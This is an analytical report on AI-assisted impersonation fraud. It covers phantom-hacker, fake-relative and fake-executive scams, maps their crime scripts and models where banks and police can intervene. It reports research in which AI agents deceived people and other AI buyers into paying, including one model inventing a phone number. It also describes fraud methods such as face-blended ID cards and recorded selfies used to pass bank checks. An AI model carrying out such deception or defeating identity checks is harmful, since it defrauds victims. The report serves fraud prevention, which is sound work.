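The offences that police have solved so far account for more than €120,000, and police estimate that the group made more than €1 million in all. At €30,000 a visit, €1 million would take about 33 collections, or three a week from early July to the date of the report. A group with several collectors could manage that, but the total is still an estimate, and an analyst could hope to code only the solved frauds one by one.

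### Official impersonation: the Ohio "phantom hacker" case

The third case led to convictions, so its record is in some places the firmest of the three. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Last of Eight Defendants Sentenced in Transnational Money Laundering “Phantom Hacker” Conspiracy*, the defendants laundered money in 2023 for fraudsters operating out of India, who took savings from victims in Ohio, Michigan, Illinois and Indiana. Six defendants pleaded guilty and a jury convicted the other two. The sentences range from two to six years.

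In a phantom hacker scam, callers persuade the victim that criminals have got into an account and that the savings in it are at risk. In a common example given by prosecutors, a fake Amazon employee reports suspicious activity, a fake Federal Trade Commission official says that someone has stolen the victim's identity, and a fake drug enforcement agent threatens arrest. The victim withdraws savings as cash or converts them into gold bars, then hands the cash or gold to a supposed officer at home or at a drop-off point such as a petrol station. The victim then receives a fake Treasury receipt.

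Prosecutors describe this as the scam's usual pattern and do not say that each Ohio victim went through all of it. They call the eight defendants money launderers but do not say which of them, if any, went to a victim's door. In-person collection is therefore a strong inference from the pattern, and the record does not support coding all eight as couriers.

The release does not mention AI, so the case gets no evidence grade. The callers may have used it, but the fraud as prosecutors describe it has no obvious need for a cloned voice, because the victim has never heard the drug enforcement agent before. The case is useful because it shows how much of the script can work without imitating anyone in particular.

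Investigators estimate that the defendants laundered tens of millions of dollars, and the court ordered them to pay nearly $4 million in restitution. These amounts again need separate entries, because the estimate may include money from victims outside this case, and a restitution order does not mean the money has been returned.

### The three tracks side by side

| Step | Executive (US indictment) | Relative (Greece) | Official (Ohio) |
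|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Alleged: accounts in nine countries, real lawyers' names | Alleged: managers, callers and collectors with separate roles | Stated: launderers in the US working for fraudsters in India |
| Choose | Alleged: accounting staff who could approve large wires | Alleged: callers looked for victims by phone | Stated: victims in four states. Unknown: how the callers chose them |
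| Contact | Alleged: written message, then phone or video call | Alleged: phone call | Inferred from the usual pattern: a warning about an account |
| Persuade | Alleged: AI imitation of the chief executive, then a false lawyer | Alleged: cloned relatives' voices, false utility and telecom staff | Inferred: a false employee, then false officials. AI not mentioned |
| Instruct payment | Alleged: the lawyer names an account | Unknown | Inferred: withdraw cash or buy gold |
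| Receive | Alleged: wire to an account the group controls | Stated: two arrests near the victim's home. Alleged: they had just taken the valuables | Inferred: handover at home or a drop-off point |
| Move | Alleged: conversion to cryptocurrency | Unknown | Stated: the defendants laundered the proceeds |
| Cash out | Alleged: members split the money. Unknown: how they spent it | Unknown | Inferred: members share out the cash and gold |
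| Close down | Unknown | Unknown | Inferred: false Treasury receipt |

The tracks are most alike during persuasion. In the executive and official tracks, one impostor hands the victim over to another who seems to confirm the story independently. The same thing happened in Dover, where a "public defender" took over from the "daughter". A cloned voice may therefore have to be convincing for only a minute or two before a stranger takes over, and the victim doesn't know how the stranger normally sounds, so can't use that to detect the fraud.

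The tracks separate at the payment. The executive track needs an account that can receive several million dollars without the bank blocking the transfer. The relative and official tracks, at least in these versions, need someone to collect valuables in person. Those two tracks have different stories and very different evidence of AI, but a measure aimed at collectors could affect both. The executive track probably joins them only when the offenders launder and divide the proceeds, and the Greek column is empty for that step.

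### How fine the steps should be

Scripts can be much coarser than this one. Leclerc and Morgenthaler describe a general cybercrime script by Sõmer, Hallaq and Watson with three steps: preparation, execution and monetisation. That is enough detail to compare fraud with other cybercrime, but too little to find a chokepoint. "Monetisation" would combine the mule's bank, the cryptocurrency exchange and the gold dealer in one step, although each could stop a different part of the crime.

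A workable rule is to start a new step whenever a different person or institution gets the chance to stop the fraud. By that rule, "instruct payment" in the executive track is three steps. The false lawyer gives the account details, the employee authorises the transfer, and somebody else releases the money. In New York the first two succeeded and the third failed. About a month later, a Rhode Island bank allegedly lost about $2.7 million to the same scheme. A script with one payment step would show only that one bank paid and the other did not. A script with three would also show that the employee was deceived in both places, as Brinsa observes, and that the outcomes differed because of what happened after that.

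Heaton argues from the indictment that the fraud succeeded because the companies' payment process accepted a convincing voice as authorisation, and that the quality of the fakes mattered less. The New York case fits this view, but it is only one case, and nobody outside the bank seems to know why the operations department intervened. The department may have had a rule that caught the transfer, or somebody there may have been lucky.

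The second test is whether the records contain enough detail to identify the step. An analyst could divide persuasion into winning trust, creating urgency and isolating the victim. Software that warns people during a call needs stages like these, and the voice-phishing study mentioned earlier used five. But most complaints are too brief to show where one stage ended and the next began, so two coders would often disagree. Steps that coders cannot reliably tell apart are better merged.

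Another reason to limit the detail in a published sequence is that it could help fraudsters. To place a safeguard, a bank needs to know that a caller discouraged the employee from consulting colleagues, but not the caller's exact words, which would be more useful to another fraudster.

### When to split a track

A separate track is worth having when a variation in the fraud changes who must take part, or what they need, over several steps. A new story alone may not do this. If the false employee claims to be from a software company instead of Amazon, the victim still withdraws the money and someone still collects it, so the analyst can record the difference in the story field.

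The payment route usually meets that standard. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Seven Defendants Sentenced to Prison for Their Participation in Transnational Telemarketing Scheme* describes a fraud that took more than $12 million from victims, whom callers told to send cheques to keep their money safe from hackers. The story is close to the one in Ohio, but a cheque does not require anyone to visit the victim. It has to reach an address and then clear through a bank account, which leaves a payee's name and gives the bank time to examine it. Grouping the two cases by story would hide the differences that matter most for prevention.

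It is harder to decide whether cash and gold need separate tracks. A victim who buys gold has to deal with a seller who might ask questions, which is an extra chance to stop the fraud. The two versions are identical from the handover onwards, so it is simpler to draw one track with a short branch for the gold purchase than to keep two.

The analyst should normally record AI use as a field in the script, not as a separate track. Keeping frauds with cloned voices in the same script as the others lets the analyst compare the later steps with and without AI and see whether the cloning changed anything. A separate track would make sense if the cases showed that AI had opened a route offenders could not use before, such as live video calls from a fake executive to a company that would never have paid on a phone call alone.

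The number of cases also limits how many tracks an analyst can use. Suppose they have 60 cases and split them by four impersonated roles, three payment routes and whether anyone reported AI. That makes 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 possible tracks, averaging 2.5 cases each. Most of those scripts would describe details peculiar to two or three frauds. Splitting by payment route alone leaves about 20 cases per track, which is enough to see whether a step recurs.

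### Two common faults

The first mistake is to copy the script from one famous case. An analyst might choose the $129 million indictment because it is recent, detailed and large, and then wrongly conclude that executive impersonation always needs a false lawyer and accounts in several countries. A smaller group could ask for a smaller payment and do without both.

A script based on a single case can miss variants of the fraud. Leukfeldt's 2014 phishing script came from one criminal organisation, whose members phoned victims to get a code and then transferred the money. Loggen and Leukfeldt's expanded 2022 script included a second variant, in which offenders obtained victims' bank cards and withdrew cash. A defence that protected only the codes would have left the cards unprotected.

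The analyst should write beside each step how many cases contain it, out of the cases whose records could have shown it. Suppose investigators identified the receiving account in 15 of 40 cases, and in 14 of those 15 it belonged to someone outside the group. The right figure is 14 out of 15, not 14 out of 40, because the account's owner is unknown in the other 25 cases. The analyst should also report the number of unknowns, since the 15 cases may be unusual.

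The second fault is to stop at the victim's payment. This happens easily when the cases come from victims, who often don't know what happened next. Choi and Lee built a script of text-message phishing in South Korea from accounts that victims had posted online. As Leclerc and Morgenthaler summarise it, the script runs from the purchase of personal data to the charges on the victim's account and leaves out what the offenders did with the proceeds. Such a script can help people recognise a false message, but it cannot show whether the offenders depended on a few accounts or a particular exchange.

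Bank records, seizure notices and laundering prosecutions can supply the later steps, but often include little about the call. The Ohio release is specific about the laundering and general about the victims, while the Dover report is specific about the victims and general about the laundering. An analyst can use both to build a script of in-person collection, as long as they keep the source for each line and don't present the result as one complete case. The empty rows for moving and cashing out in the Greek column should stay, because somebody presumably had to turn the jewellery or other valuables into money, and a dealer may have seen them.

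## Deciding which steps are still human, physical or financial

The three scripts have people at almost every step, but some of those steps may not need them. A group may employ callers because software cannot do the job, or because callers are cheap and the managers know how to use them. To tell which steps need people, an analyst has to consider what would happen if software took over.

### Three questions for each step

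1. Do the records show a person doing it?
2. Could software available now do it instead?
3. What would still be missing if it did?

The analyst can answer the first question from the coded cases, counting only those whose records could have shown the step. For the second, the analyst should note whether the evidence is a real case, a test or only someone's expectation. The third question is easy to forget. For example, software can write a convincing payment instruction, but the instruction is useless without an account to receive the money.

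Collecting valuables, for example, is still a human and physical step. Greek police arrested two alleged collectors. Software could book a driver so that no member of the group goes near the victim, but the driver is still a person who has to come to the house.

### Contact and persuasion

The most detailed evidence about who talks to victims comes from romance-investment scams, in which offenders build a relationship with the victim and then steer them to a fake investment. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 145 insiders and five victims, conducted between 2022 and 2025. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level workers, most of them survivors of trafficking. The other 30 included team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists. These scams take longer than a false bail call, and the victim has no initial reason to trust the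 offender. But much of the work is the same, because someone has to contact strangers under a false identity and keep them talking.

Gressel and colleagues divide the scam into a "hook" (first contact), a "line" (weeks of building trust) and a "sinker" (getting the money). In one division of about 300 staff in Myanmar, 87% worked on the hook and the line. The other 13% got the money out of victims, laundered it, managed the workers or ran the technology. This split comes from a single division and may not hold elsewhere, but it suggests that most of the labour in such a group is conversation.

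From late 2024 the researchers also asked about AI, and all 34 insiders they interviewed in that period said they used ChatGPT every day. Insiders routinely used AI to polish and translate messages, draft replies from the chat history and swap faces in short video calls. Fewer than 35% described more ambitious pilots, such as having one worker use AI to answer several victims at once. Nobody reported software that handled the whole trust-building stage. Insiders said the main obstacle was cost, because trafficked labour was still cheaper than access to the models.

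More recent evidence suggests that each worker can now handle far more victims. ABC News' *Four days to make victims fall in love* (2026), an Associated Press investigation, includes an interview with Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, whom traffickers took to a scam centre in Myanmar. He said he chatted with more than 100 people at once, using software built with American AI models. Records he smuggled out show about 50,000 targets in a month. A person still did the work, but he could have given each target very little attention.

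Gressel and colleagues also tested whether software could build trust by itself. Volunteers exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. They thought both partners were people, but one was an AI agent, built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, that delayed its replies and added typing errors. The human partners came from the lead author's university, had six hours of training and sent the messages as part of their normal work. On the last day, each partner tried to persuade the volunteer to install a harmless app.

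Of the 32 people who enrolled, 22 finished. They trusted the AI partner more than the human partner (p = 0.007 for the overall score), and 46% (about ten people) installed the app the AI recommended, compared with 18% (about four) for the human. With numbers this small, the difference in compliance is less certain than the difference in trust. An exact test for paired answers (McNemar's) gives p ≈ 0.03 if all four who installed the human's app also installed the AI's, and p ≈ 0.18 if none of them did. The human also recommended a puzzle app and the AI a productivity app, which could account for some of the gap.

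The experiment is good evidence that software can keep up a false identity for a week with people who have agreed to keep talking. It did not test whether software can get a stranger to reply or to hand over their savings. The human partners had no experience of fraud, so they may have been easier to outperform than a practised scammer.

*I Do Intend to Deliver* (Squire, 2026) tested a smaller fraud that included a request for money. Ten current models each played a seller who offers free garden furniture and asks for a $70 delivery fee in advance. The buyers paid in 737 of 1,200 conversations (61%), usually by the third turn. Running both sides cost about 2.5 cents per payment. Some sellers invented an identity when a wary buyer asked for one. One model, Kimi, gave a made-up phone number to the wariest type of buyer in 16 conversations, and the buyer paid in all 16.

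The buyers were also AI models, and the money was imaginary, so 61% is not an estimate of how many people would pay. The test left out creating the listing and opening the payment account, and the seller's instructions included account names to use. A real fraudster would still need those accounts. For live calls, Squire cites Fang and colleagues, who built voice agents that carried out common phone scams from start to finish.

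### Why "human operators remain critical" may not last

Across all 145 interviews, insiders said senior specialists take over when it is time to get large sums from the victim. Gressel and colleagues conclude that "human operators remain critical" and expect people to keep handling this final stage even if software takes over the rest.

The interviews are good evidence of how these groups divide the work, but weaker evidence of what software can do. Some date from 2022, when few scam groups could have tried a capable chatbot. Managers keep the final stage for their best staff because a mistake could waste weeks of work. They would be cautious about untested software for the same reason, but that caution could disappear once a rival made money with it. Cost is also a temporary obstacle if model prices keep falling or police raids make it harder to hold workers in compounds.

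So the claim could be true of an organisation today and false a year later, without any technical breakthrough. One part of it should last longer, because the senior staff also run the fake investment platforms and the laundering, and the fraud still needs an account to receive the money, even if an AI does the talking well.

### Where offenders talk about AI

Criminals' own discussions are another source of evidence. *All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, 2026) collected posts and comments from February 2018 to January 2026 in nine fraud communities on Dread, a dark-web forum. It sorted the communities into six stages of fraud and counted mentions of 32 AI-related terms, such as "ChatGPT" and "deepfake".

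| Stage | Main subject | Posts and comments | AI mentions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Hacking tools | 65,332 | 682 | 1.04% |
| Data acquisition | Stolen card and personal data | 102,059 | 96 | 0.09% |
| Technique | Fraud methods | 171,290 | 286 | 0.17% |
| Identity | Forged documents | 16,645 | 30 | 0.18% |
| Execution | Banks and their defences | 6,467 | 3 | 0.05% |
| Extraction | Laundering and cash-out | 11,231 | 5 | 0.04% |

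Only 8 of the 1,102 mentions come from the last two stages. The small size of those communities does not fully explain the low count. If the laundering community had mentioned AI as often as the nine communities did overall, it would have produced about 33 mentions instead of 5. The hacking community raises that average a great deal, but even without it the expected number is about 15.

AI also reached the last two stages late. After ChatGPT was released in November 2022, mentions of AI across the nine communities rose from 1.4 to 29.1 a month. The first mention in the execution stage came 18 months after the release, and the first in the laundering community came after 27 months. These delays are based on only three and five mentions, which are too few to forecast when launderers will adopt the next tool.

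The larger problem is that the study counts words, and a launderer can use AI without mentioning it on a forum. Scam compounds train their own workers and have little reason to discuss their methods on an English-language forum. The study's stages also differ from the steps of an impersonation script. Its "execution" stage covers discussion of banks' defences, so the low count there does not conflict with the interviews, in which every insider reported using ChatGPT to talk to victims.

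Activity on the forum supports the idea that laundering is specialised work. Only 259 users posted in both the execution and extraction stages, compared with about 892 expected by chance given how active users were. Laundering posts also attracted the most replies, perhaps because each case involves different funds and countries. Sundriyal and colleagues expect that if AI becomes useful in actual operations, it will appear in the laundering discussions first.

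### The victim as a human step

In an authorised payment, the payer is one of the people the fraud depends on. Hong Kong Free Press' *Multinational loses HK$200 million to deepfake video conference scam* (2024) describes a company that lost about US$26 million in 15 transfers after an employee received video calls from fake executives.

Account takeover is a partial exception. The offender may pose as the bank's support staff, get into the victim's account and send the money without them. The FBI counted about 4,700 such complaints in 2025, with $359.7 million in losses. When the offender relies on impersonation, the victim still has to give them access, so the human step comes earlier.

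Even when a step needs the victim, the victim may not notice the fraud. In 2025 the FBI contacted 3,780 victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud to warn them, and 78% did not know they were being scammed.

How the victim pays determines what the offenders need next. The FBI has charted the payment types victims report for each kind of fraud. For business email compromise, which includes most executive impersonation, 86% of reported payments are wire transfers or similar bank transfers. For investment fraud, 72% are in cryptocurrency. No payment type reaches half in the other tracks. The most common type accounts for 43% of reported payments in tech support fraud, 40% in government impersonation and 31% in romance fraud, the category that also includes false bail calls.

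Executive impersonation therefore depends heavily on banks, and investment fraud depends heavily on cryptocurrency. Someone posing as an official has several ways to get paid, so closing one of them would probably stop a smaller share of those frauds.

These shares measure how often victims report each payment type, and a rare type can still account for large losses. The FBI's key has seven types, including cash but not gold. The gold courier scams mentioned earlier make up only 0.9% of tech support and government impersonation complaints but 10.6% of the losses, assuming they all belong to those two categories. An analyst who looked only at the chart could easily overlook the courier. The chart shows just five types for each fraud, and their shares add up to 100%, so the FBI probably left less common types out of the calculation.

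### Receiving and moving the money

A wire transfer needs a receiving account, which somebody has to open. The US Department of Justice's *Two Key Members of Chinese Money Laundering Network Charged* summarises an indictment of Zhuoying Chen and Haojie Zhang, two New Yorkers. Prosecutors allege that between 2020 and 2022 the pair managed more than a dozen people in Queens and Brooklyn, who opened 140 bank accounts in the names of about 45 shell companies. The network allegedly used these accounts to launder at least $43 million from investment scams, and the defendants then arranged to send the money abroad. No court has tested these allegations.

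The averages are about three accounts per company and $307,000 per account. If the network had 13 account openers, each opened about 11 accounts and handled $3.3 million on average. Laundering may therefore need far fewer people than conversation does, but a bank must accept them as customers. The indictment covers a period that ended in 2022, so it cannot show whether software could replace those people now.

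Account holders may not know they are part of a fraud. In March 2025, according to the FBI, a home buyer in Missouri wired more than $1.3 million to a fraudulent account. The account's owner was also a victim of an overpayment scam, in which someone "accidentally" pays too much and asks for the difference back. The owner had instructions to send $1 million on to Hong Kong.

In Hong Kong, offenders used other people's digital identities in a similar way. Lo's *13 arrested over HK$113 million laundered using government's 'iAM Smart' app* reports that a syndicate advertised fake cleaning jobs. Police suspect the 13 people they arrested of using victims' accounts on the government's identity app to launder money through mule accounts. Much of the work was digital, but the syndicate still needed real people's identities.

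### The whole script

The table below applies the three questions to the general script. It splits the payment and receipt steps where versions of the script have different requirements. Evidence is "strong" if several independent case records agree, "moderate" if it comes from interviews, tests or one or two cases, and "thin" if it is mostly inference.

| Step | Person in the records? | Could software do it now? | What would still be missing | Classification | Evidence |
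|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare accounts | Yes | Partly, with forged identity checks | A real identity to copy, and a bank that accepts it | Financial, usually human | Strong |
| Choose the target | Yes | Probably | Information about the victim | May not need a person | Thin |
| Make contact | Yes, often with AI tools | Yes, at least in writing | Phone lines or social media accounts | May not need a person | Moderate |
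| Persuade | Yes, often with AI tools | Yes in tests | Proof that it works on real victims with large sums | Human today, perhaps not for long | Moderate |
| Give payment details | Yes | Yes | A working account, wallet or meeting place | May not need a person | Moderate |
| Pay | Yes, the victim or an employee | Only with access to the payer's money | That access | Human and financial | Strong |
| Receive a bank transfer | Yes | Partly | An account that passes the bank's checks | Financial, usually human | Strong |
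| Receive cryptocurrency | Not necessarily | Yes | A way for the victim to buy it | Financial | Strong |
| Receive cash or gold | Yes | No | Someone to collect it | Human and physical | Strong |
| Move the money | Yes | Partly | More accounts or wallets, or transport for cash | Financial, sometimes human or physical | Moderate |
| Cash out | Records rarely show it | Partly for cryptocurrency, not for goods | An exchange, a dealer or a buyer | Financial, often human or physical | Thin |
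| Close down | Records rarely show it | Probably | Little | May not need a person | Thin |

The evidence on cashing out is weak, which is a serious gap because cashing out could be one of the hardest steps to automate. Someone has to buy the gold or jewellery, and an exchange may ask who owns the cryptocurrency.

### Could forged identities replace mules?

Some researchers expect AI to remove the need for a human account holder. *When AI Meets Wall Street*, a 2026 survey of AI in finance, warns that deepfakes can defeat identity checks and create synthetic mule accounts that launder money "without a physical trace". Cases from Hong Kong support the claim about identity checks better than the claim about synthetic mule accounts.

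South China Morning Post's *Hong Kong loan scammers using AI alter identity card photos, police say* (2025) describes a group that allegedly used AI to blend its members' faces with the photos on lost identity cards. Members uploaded the altered cards with selfies, passed the checks, opened bank accounts, and applied for loans and credit cards. They then transferred the proceeds to 18 "stooge" accounts, the local term for mule accounts. According to The Standard's *Police dismantle AI driven fraud syndicate arresting 22*, those arrested included many holders of these accounts. The group apparently still wanted mules to receive the money, even though it could open accounts in other people's names.

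An earlier group had more trouble turning forged identities into money. The Standard's *Six arrested for defrauding HK$200,000 using deepfake face swap program* reports that the group used identity cards stolen from at least eight people to open 54 bank accounts, or about seven per card if there were only eight cards. It also made up to 90 loan applications, of which four succeeded. Even with face-swapping, the group still needed real identities, though it could use each one several times.

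A mule may also have less to do after opening the account. The Standard's *Three arrested, 274m seized as police uncover cross border money laundering ring* describes a group that recruited people from mainland China to open accounts at digital banks in Hong Kong, then allegedly used pre-recorded selfie videos to get past the banks' facial recognition. With such videos, a group may need to film the account holder only once. Mok's *3 arrested in Hong Kong, mainland Chinese operation targeting money launderers* puts the suspected laundering at HK$274 million (about US$35 million).

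In real cases, fraudsters have used forged checks to open accounts and recorded faces to help operate them. A laundering chain with no human account holders is still only expected, though the Hong Kong cases make it plausible.

### Does cryptocurrency remove the need for an account?

Anyone can create a cryptocurrency wallet without a bank or an identity check, so a fraud paid in cryptocurrency does not need a mule to receive the money. Offenders already use this route on a large scale, and it does not require AI. The FBI recorded 181,565 complaints involving cryptocurrency in 2025, with $11.4 billion in losses, or 54% of all losses reported that year.

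The victim still has to obtain the cryptocurrency. Most people would have to pay an exchange from a bank account or feed cash into a cryptocurrency kiosk, a machine that resembles a cash dispenser. According to CU Times' *New FBI report shows internet crimes continued to soar in 2025* (2026), complaints involving kiosks rose from 10,593 in 2024 to more than 13,000 in 2025, and losses rose from $246 million to $389 million. Using a kiosk is still a physical step, but the victim takes the cash to the machine instead of a courier carrying it to the offenders.

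The offenders also have to turn the cryptocurrency into something they can spend. If they use an exchange that checks its customers, they may still need a mule or a forged identity, but later in the script. In the executive impersonation indictment, the money allegedly went through bank accounts before the group converted it to cryptocurrency, so the group still needed bank accounts.

### What if AI agents can pay?

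An AI agent is a program that can carry out a series of actions for its user, which may include sending money. An offender could use one to split a deposit and pass it through several accounts before a bank reacts. The FBI already sees account takeovers with 50 or more transfers to different accounts at several banks at once, though it does not attribute them to AI. An agent might do this faster or more cheaply, but it would still need as many accounts to receive the money.

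The change would be bigger if victims let agents pay on their behalf. The offender might then have to deceive a program instead of a person, and the "human" label on the payment would no longer fit. Squire's test gives a first indication of what could happen, because its buyers were AI models deciding whether to pay. When the seller went along with the fraud, the three less guarded types of buyer paid in 87% to 92% of conversations, and the most guarded type paid in 21%. All the buyers were instructed to want the furniture and to accept a delivery fee, so a real payment agent with stricter instructions might pay offenders much less often.

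None of the Hong Kong cases or American indictments described here involves an agent that paid on a victim's behalf, so this change is still a prediction. If such a case appears, the analyst should separate the agent's decision to pay from any approval that its owner or the bank still has to give. A fraud that needs only the agent's decision would have no human step left on the victim's side.

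## Ranking the steps as places to intervene

Offenders can easily replace some of the people their frauds depend on. The ride-share drivers who carried boxes of bail money in Florida had to turn up in person, but the offenders could have booked another within minutes. To judge whether a step is a chokepoint, the analyst has to ask what offenders would do if they lost it.

### Six criteria and how to score them

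*Click Trajectories*, a 2011 study by Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues of the business behind email spam, looked for stages where spammers had few alternatives and would find it expensive to switch. For impersonation fraud, it helps to break that idea into six criteria.

| Criterion | Question | How to score it |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Does the fraud fail without this step? | Share of completed frauds that include it, among cases whose records could show it |
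| Lack of substitutes | What could offenders use instead? | How often a blocked attempt continued in another way |
| Concentration | How many people or firms control what the step needs? | Share of cases that involve the largest few banks, dealers or recruiters |
| Limited capacity | How many frauds can one account or courier serve? | Payments per account, or visits per courier, before offenders lose it, and the time they need to replace it |
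| Visibility | Can a defender see the step in time to act? | Share of cases with a warning sign, and the delay before the money moved on |
| Cost to honest users | Whom else would a measure delay or exclude? | Records of ordinary customers, since case files contain only frauds |

In an earlier example, 14 of the 15 receiving accounts that investigators identified belonged to someone outside the group. That is 93%, but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval runs from about 70% to 99%. Even 100% would show only that offenders used such accounts, perhaps because they were the cheapest option. Blocked attempts are better evidence of whether offenders can replace the step. If banks blocked 20 transfers and eight of the victims then paid in some other way, offenders replaced the step 40% of the time.

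A useful measure of concentration is the effective number of providers, which is 1 divided by the sum of the providers' squared shares. Suppose 50 receiving accounts include 20 at one bank, 10 at another and one each at 20 more. The sum is 0.4² + 0.2² + 20 × 0.02² = 0.208, so the 22 banks are as concentrated as about five banks of equal size. The analyst should also compare each bank's share of mule accounts with its share of all accounts, because a bank that holds 40% of a country's accounts would probably have about 40% of the mule accounts even if its checks were as good as other banks' checks.

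The measure also has to describe who controls a step, which can differ from who writes about it. Sundriyal and colleagues found that the most active tenth of authors on the dark-web forum Dread wrote 62.5% of the material on fraud techniques but only 48.7% of the material on laundering. A few people who never post could still control most of the accounts used for laundering.

Visibility is useful only if the defender has time to act. *PixSim* (2026), a simulator of fraud on Brazil's instant-payment system, uses a median delay of three minutes before the first onward transfer, based on a real case. The simulated analysts can review a limited number of alerts, and a suspicious payment goes through if no one reviews it before the holding period ends.

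Defenders can sometimes identify a receiving account before a victim pays into it. Scambaiters pose as victims until the offender gives them payment details, which they can pass on to the bank. *Send to which account?* (2025) evaluates a system that used language models to do this with real scammers for five months. *Victim as a Service* (2025) describes another system, which places invented victims online and waits for scammers to contact them. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (Satyam, Siadati and colleagues, 2026) cites a deployment with more than 2,600 conversations, in which about 32% of those that matured produced payment details.

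A check can delay many honest payments for each fraud it stops, because fraud is rare. According to the figures in *PixSim*, Brazilian banks accept refund claims for fraud on about 56 in every million instant payments. If a check stopped 80% of those frauds and delayed 1% of honest payments, then in a million payments it would stop about 45 frauds and delay about 10,000 honest payments, or roughly 220 for each fraud stopped.

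The analyst should first select the steps that are necessary to the fraud and lack substitutes, then use the other criteria to help choose among them. Simply adding up the six scores could rank a step highly because it is visible and cheap to police, even if offenders could do without it.

### What a cut at one step is worth

The expected loss from a type of fraud is

*L* = *N* × *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₖ × *A*

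where *N* is the number of attempts, each *p* is the share of attempts that get past a step after reaching it, and *A* is the average loss. Suppose offenders contact 100,000 people, 2% reply, 5% of those pay, 80% of the payments reach the offenders, and the average loss is $5,000. The total is $400,000.

If the number of attempts stays fixed, halving any one of the three rates halves the total, and any other proportional cut likewise has the same effect at every step. These cuts may not be equally hard to achieve, since halving the reply rate means lowering it from 2% to 1%, while the share of payments that get through would have to fall from 80% to 40%.

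The calculation assumes that a measure at one step does not change the pass rates at later steps. If a warning mostly stops people who would have changed their minds at the bank anyway, fewer frauds will reach the bank, but a larger share of those will succeed. The saving will then be smaller than calculated.

A bigger problem is that offenders choose *N*, the number of people they contact. When every contact takes up a caller's time, offenders may be unable to make many more. But AI can make contacts very cheap, as in Squire's simulated delivery-fee fraud, so a group can respond to a lower pass rate by contacting more people.

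### When contacts are cheap

Once contacts are cheap, the number of completed frauds may depend on how many payments the group can receive:

completed frauds = the smaller of *N* × *q* and *M* × *k*

Here *q* is the share of contacts that lead to a payment, *M* is the number of mule accounts available in a week, and *k* is the number of payments each account can receive before a bank freezes it. In the example below, 100,000 contacts a week lead to 100 payments, and 40 mule accounts can each receive two.

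| Situation | Payments induced | Cash-out capacity | Completed frauds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 80 | 80 |
| Halve persuasion | 50 | 80 | 50 |
| Halve persuasion, then offenders double their contacts | 100 | 80 | 80 |
| Halve account life | 100 | 40 | 40 |
| Halve account life, then offenders find ten more mules | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Unlimited capacity | 100 | No limit | 100 |
| Unlimited capacity, halve account life | 100 | No limit | 100 |
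| Unlimited capacity, halve persuasion | 50 | No limit | 50 |

At the start, the group induces more payments than it can receive. Mule accounts are therefore the binding constraint, the step whose limited capacity sets how many frauds the group can complete in a week. More persuasive AI would not help. If the group doubled its success rate, it would induce 200 payments but could still complete only 80 frauds. Cutting its original success rate by up to 20% would not reduce that number either.

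Halving persuasion reduces the total, but the group can offset this by contacting another 100,000 people. Shorter account life is harder to offset. Each mule's account now receives one payment instead of two, so each new mule is worth less to the group. Ten more mules restore only ten frauds, and the group would have to add 40, doubling its original number, to return to 80.

Suppose a contact costs one cent and a mule costs $500. The group can then replace the 30 frauds it lost to weaker persuasion for $1,000, or about $33 each, while replacing the frauds it lost to shorter account life costs $500 each. These prices are invented, so an analyst would need to find out how much offenders must actually spend to replace each fraud that a measure prevents.

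Receiving payments is not a chokepoint if a group has unlimited capacity to do so, as it might if it uses cryptocurrency wallets. Closing its wallets sooner would then achieve nothing, and if persuasion became half as effective, the group could double its contacts and return to 100 frauds. In practice, the exchanges that victims and offenders use may still limit payments.

The formula counts frauds, not money lost. A group short of accounts may save them for the victims with the most to lose, so halving account life could reduce losses by less than half.

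Satyam and colleagues simulated a campaign that starts with 50 mule accounts and loses one whenever a scambaiter obtains its details. When the scammers made contacts eight times faster, the campaign ended after 672 conversations instead of 681, and after about two hours instead of 16. The scammers ran out of accounts in all 16 runs, but that was inevitable because they had no way to get more in the model. Spreading the same number of scambaiters over eight times as many contacts made them harder to run into, and the campaign lasted for 3,934 conversations instead of 1,077.

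A different model can produce a different ranking. *Disrupting the scammer lifecycle* (2025) models scams like an epidemic, in which people move between groups such as "susceptible", "victim" and "active scammer". It finds that people's susceptibility is a primary driver of how scams spread. But the model does not include mule accounts, so it could not have shown that they are the constraint.

Case records may show whether a fraud group is short of accounts or victims. If callers tell victims to wait until an account is ready, or keep giving out accounts that banks have already frozen, the group is probably short of accounts. If its accounts sit empty for days, it is probably short of victims.

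### Several routes for the money

A group that loses one payment route may have others. The graph below shows a group that persuades victims to make 100 payments a week and has three routes for receiving them. The number beside each route is its weekly capacity.

```
               +-- bank transfer ---> mule accounts (80) --+
               |                                           |
victims (100) -+-- cryptocurrency --> wallets (30) --------+-> offenders
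               |                                           |
               +-- cash or gold ----> couriers (10) -------+
```

The three routes can handle 120 payments between them, so the group completes all 100 frauds. Halving the life of its mule accounts cuts that route's capacity to 40. If callers can move any victim to another route, the group can still complete 40 + 30 + 10 = 80 frauds. The measure prevents 20 frauds, compared with 40 when the group had only mule accounts. Closing the mule-account route completely would still leave 40 frauds, and halving the capacity of all three routes would leave 60.

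In network theory, a "cut" is a set of links whose removal separates the source from the destination. The most that can flow through a network equals the capacity of its smallest cut (the max-flow min-cut theorem). In this graph, any cut that stops the money after it leaves the victims must include all three routes, so defenders may have to narrow several at once.

If routes meet further on, their meeting point may be a better target. Suppose the bank and cryptocurrency routes both end at an exchange that can handle 50 of the group's payments a week. The group can then complete at most 60 frauds a week, 50 through the exchange and 10 through couriers. The laundering rings in *PixSim* are similar, with six mule accounts feeding one hub. Closing the hub would block all six, at least until the ring opened another hub.

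Victims cannot always switch to another payment route. Suppose 70 of the 100 can pay only by bank transfer, 20 only in cryptocurrency and 10 only in cash. Halving the life of the mule accounts then leaves 40 + 20 + 10 = 70 frauds instead of 80. Pandey, Brunt and McCoy (2017), in *Undermining Cybercrime*, found that customers of vDOS, a service that overwhelmed websites with traffic for a fee, were unlikely to switch to Bitcoin if they had used regulated payment methods. The service had turned to Bitcoin after researchers and police disrupted its access to PayPal. Fraud victims may switch more readily because a caller is pressing them to pay and explaining how.

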